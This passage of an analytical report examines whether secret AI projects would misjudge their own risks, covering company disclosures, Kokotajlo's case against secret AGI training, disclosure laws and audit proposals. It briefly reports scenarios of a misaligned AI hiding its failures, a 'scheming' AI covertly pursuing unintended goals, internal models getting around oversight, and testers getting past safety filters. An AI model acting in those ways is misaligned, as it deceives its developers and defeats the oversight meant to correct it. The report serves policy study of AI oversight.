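Anthropic appears in most of these examples because it has published long risk reports and let outsiders criticize them. Some of the most damaging information came from the company itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report in August that its safeguards against helping people build biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations for about eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures from the same report, including a case in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

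A company that kept quiet about similar failures would have a cleaner public record, and a fully secret project might have no known problems at all. The number of known problems depends partly on how hard people have looked for them, as it does with retractions in scientific journals.

METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies it studied, so its study does not show which one assesses risk best. To compare them fairly, evaluators would need similar access to each company, the same questions and the same rules on redaction. So far, companies have mostly negotiated those terms individually.

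## Would a secret AI project misjudge its own risks?

METR can check a company's risk assessment only if the company agrees to share the evidence. An AI project that let in no outside reviewers would have to find its own mistakes. How much that would matter depends partly on what the project keeps secret.

### Trade secrets, internal models and classified projects

AI companies guard trade secrets, such as training methods, mainly from competitors. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had also compartmentalized its work internally, restricting the sharing of code, data and even conversations between teams, including for a model called o1. Some safety research also stays private. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that this makes researchers duplicate each other's work and leaves other companies without techniques that could make their models safer.

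A company may also keep a whole model to itself. Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model in its own work, whether or not it releases the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects some of what companies have revealed. Anthropic's staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development and reported that it made them four times as productive on average. OpenAI's researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. Outsiders therefore know that companies use models internally, but they know little about what particular unreleased models can do or are allowed to do.

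A classified government project would be secret by law. The US government has instead announced a partly classified system for reviewing private companies' models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, told agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to qualify. Companies may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners.

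The order did not classify the rules for this voluntary review, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House chose not to publish them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules", as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). A columnist in Semafor pointed out that governments do not test drugs or cars by secret methods, but suspected officials had little worth hiding yet.

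In October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its job is to coordinate federal work on AI. It held its first official meeting on 15 October and has 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force will commission a study of AI risks and set up a system for companies to report incidents.

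Neither the order nor the task force's announced work includes building an advanced AI model in secret. Official silence is not evidence of such a project, because the government would be just as silent if none existed.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made the best-known case against developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret. His *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the group, defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

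He estimated that companies typically told the public about a new capability three to nine months after they had it. He expected leaders to wait longer once AI could automate their research, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and government intervention. Since AI would do much of the work, fewer people would need to know.

In a secret project, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. These leaders would want to believe that they had not been taking huge risks. They would also hesitate to bring in outside experts, who might leak, and this would leave few independent critics to correct them.

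Kokotajlo compared this with the wartime debate about igniting the atmosphere, but expected "fewer calculations and more speculation". He added that some failures would be unusually hard to correct because a misaligned AI might try to hide them. He concluded that the project would most likely produce a misaligned superhuman AI that its leaders believed was safe. He also warned that a tiny group controlling a safe AI could seize power, which is a serious objection to secrecy but not an error in risk assessment.

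### How well the premises hold

GPT-4 is one case that fits Kokotajlo's estimate of the delay. OpenAI finished the main stage of training it about seven months before releasing it, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. But companies sometimes reveal a model's abilities before release, as Anthropic did when it published detailed test results for Mythos Preview that showed a large jump in its hacking ability. It is still only a prediction that a company would deliberately stay silent about AGI for a long time.

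A few dozen reviewers may be enough to catch some flaws. Suppose 36 people check a model independently. If each has a 10 percent chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one will notice it is 98 percent. If the flaw is so subtle that each has only a 1 percent chance, that figure falls to 30 percent. Ten times as many reviewers would raise it to 97 percent. Kokotajlo thinks openness would bring in 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower, which would help most with subtle flaws.

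A secret project could use AI to do more of the checking, but copies of the same model would probably share blind spots. Worse, a company might unknowingly replace its safety researchers with a "scheming" AI that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025).

It is harder to test whether the project's members would share assumptions and pressures. The experimental evidence that insulation harms a group's judgment is thin. AI researchers also have a strong reason to be careful, as the wartime physicists did, because they would be among the victims if they lost control of their model. But people who want to go ahead can interpret ambiguous test results in their own favor without noticing. The AEC's leaders hoped for reassuring reactor studies even though they had access to the unfavorable ones.

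There is better evidence that outside critics can correct insiders. Charnock and colleagues describe how British and American government testers examined unreleased versions of safety filters at Anthropic and OpenAI. The testers found several ways to get past the filters, and the companies used these findings to strengthen them. Even critics without such access may not be badly informed. Redwood Research reports that some company employees moderately changed their views on misalignment after learning private information, while others found it made little difference. Private information could matter more if secret models became far more capable than public ones.

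Kokotajlo's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the project keeping such critics out. Their exclusion is plausible but not inevitable, since weapons programs admitted JASON and the Drell panel. Even if admitted, critics might be ignored, and Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would make the final decisions even under his proposals.

Together, Kokotajlo's premises give good reason to expect a secret project to miss more flaws than an open one with the same staff. They do not show that a misaligned AI is the most likely outcome, because that also depends on how difficult alignment is. He gave rough probabilities for different outcomes but warned that they were very difficult to estimate. The probabilities add up to only 95 percent and include two categories he did not define, so they indicate little beyond how worried he was.

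### Reasons for keeping some things secret

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, rates leading companies' security as roughly good enough to disrupt criminals but not hostile governments. Kokotajlo agrees that terrorists must not get the weights, but he wants companies to publish what their models can do and why they believe the models are safe, which they can do without releasing the weights.

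He also wants at least 10,000 outside researchers to get monitored access to the models that companies use internally. This would create more openings for attackers. In April 2026 an unauthorized group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor.

Disclosure could also help rivals. A commenter on the forum version of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argued that it would point competitors toward the right research, help them attract investment and let them train their own models on the leading model's answers. Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he feared it would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he came to think rivals were already racing about as hard as they could and China would learn the secrets anyway, noting that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

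That comparison is less convincing for competing American companies, which probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. Another commenter thought the important question was whether a closer race would make companies spend less on safety, but neither side offered a measurement.

Some findings are dangerous in themselves, especially those about biological weapons. To discover the worst a model can do, researchers may need a version that does not refuse harmful requests. Monitoring these researchers is difficult because a legitimate tester and an attacker may ask the same questions. One commenter suggested having people review roughly one in every thousand conversations. That might deter misuse, but reviewers could easily miss a single dangerous answer.

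A small team can also act quickly. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use, and a public consultation could not have finished in that time. But speed helps only after someone has recognized the danger, and a team that can stop using a model within hours can expand its use just as fast. Companies could still act immediately and publish their reasoning soon afterward.

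### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition had a tested theory and a huge margin for error, but AI developers have no comparable theory. Kokotajlo writes that no "laws of cognition" let them calculate which goals a model will acquire in training. Tests are a weaker substitute and are becoming less reliable. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

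Secrecy is more dangerous without a theory, because a closed team would be interpreting ambiguous evidence rather than checking a calculation. The lack of a theory also limits how much openness can help, because outside critics do not have one either. They might propose better tests and still disagree about the results, much as climate scientists disagree about smoke from burning cities.

Anyone can test a released AI model, an advantage that critics of nuclear programs didn't have. Nobody outside the weapons program could experiment with a hydrogen bomb, and Japanese chemists could study Bravo only because its ash fell on a fishing boat. Problems in a released model may also point to problems in a secret one, so Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose whether their internal models belong to the same family as their public ones.

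This advantage disappears if companies keep their best models to themselves. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that develop them, and think companies may never release some of them. Such a model could help train its successor before any outsider had tested either one. It might also have fewer safeguards than a public model. Unlike a nuclear test, its use might leave no evidence outside the company.

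Using a model internally first can also be the cautious choice. A company can limit access to a few employees, watch what the model does and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The level of protection depends on the monitoring, which Anthropic has admitted was missing in at least one case.

### What developers must disclose

California, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules relevant to internal deployment. The two state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

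| Rule | What it requires | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | A published account of how the company manages catastrophic risk, including from internal use | The public, with redactions |
| | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | A published safety framework similar to California's | The public |
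| | A yearly independent audit of the company's compliance, from 2028 | An outside auditor |
| EU code of practice (2025) | A description of how the company uses each model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models | The EU's AI Office |

SB 53 specifically covers the danger that a model used internally might get around the company's oversight. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, companies may redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. The quarterly summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

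With a seven-month delay like GPT-4's, state officials would normally receive at least two summaries before the public saw the model, but these would contain the company's conclusions and not necessarily the evidence needed to check them. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal deployment a company must reveal. An agency that receives only a summary may be no better than the public at spotting an omitted process.

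Illinois tries to address this with audits, under a law that takes effect in January 2027. Violations can cost a company up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But a compliance audit only checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, and that framework could leave out the most important danger.

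### Would the rules reach a classified project?

A secret AI laboratory run by the US government would probably fall outside all of these rules. States generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

California might still count a private company working under a secret contract as a large developer, but the company could redact its published framework on national security grounds. It also could not lawfully give classified details to state officials who lacked clearance, so the state might receive a report that omitted the project entirely.

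The June executive order would not fill this gap. It is voluntary, and it ties the government's access to a planned release, so the government might never see a model that a company didn't intend to release. If the government were building the model itself, it would be reviewing its own work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the unpublished framework also excludes open models, which outsiders can examine most easily.

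### Proposals for disclosure and auditing

Kokotajlo's proposals would let the most people scrutinize AI projects. He wants chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Once their models passed certain test scores, companies would publish their best internal results and a safety case, a written argument that the public is not in danger. Employees could criticize the safety case publicly without asking permission. *Model access for third parties*, a forum post from July 2026, focuses on giving outsiders access to companies' best internal models.

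Charnock and colleagues would publish summaries and give the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted evaluators. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. The paper gives priority to four questions:

- What worrying behavior does the company monitor, and how would it respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
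- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to the company's training systems does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is especially useful because its answer is a number an auditor could check against the company's records. Charnock and colleagues admit that readers would find much of the rest hard to verify. They also warn that a company expecting to publish its findings may examine itself less closely.

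*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes verification audits that would examine an AI company as a whole, including its internal deployments and how it makes safety decisions. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second gives auditors more private information, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels, the highest of which would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

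The same proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they had audited. Its standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a friendly reviewer. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, which matters for a risk estimate that relies on a model's abilities being limited.

Audits work well for checking whether a company's claims are true but less well for finding dangers nobody has considered, so publishing the safety case would still be valuable. A classified project could not give 10,000 researchers access to its models, but it could accept auditors chosen by Congress and publish much of its safety case without revealing the weights or training methods.
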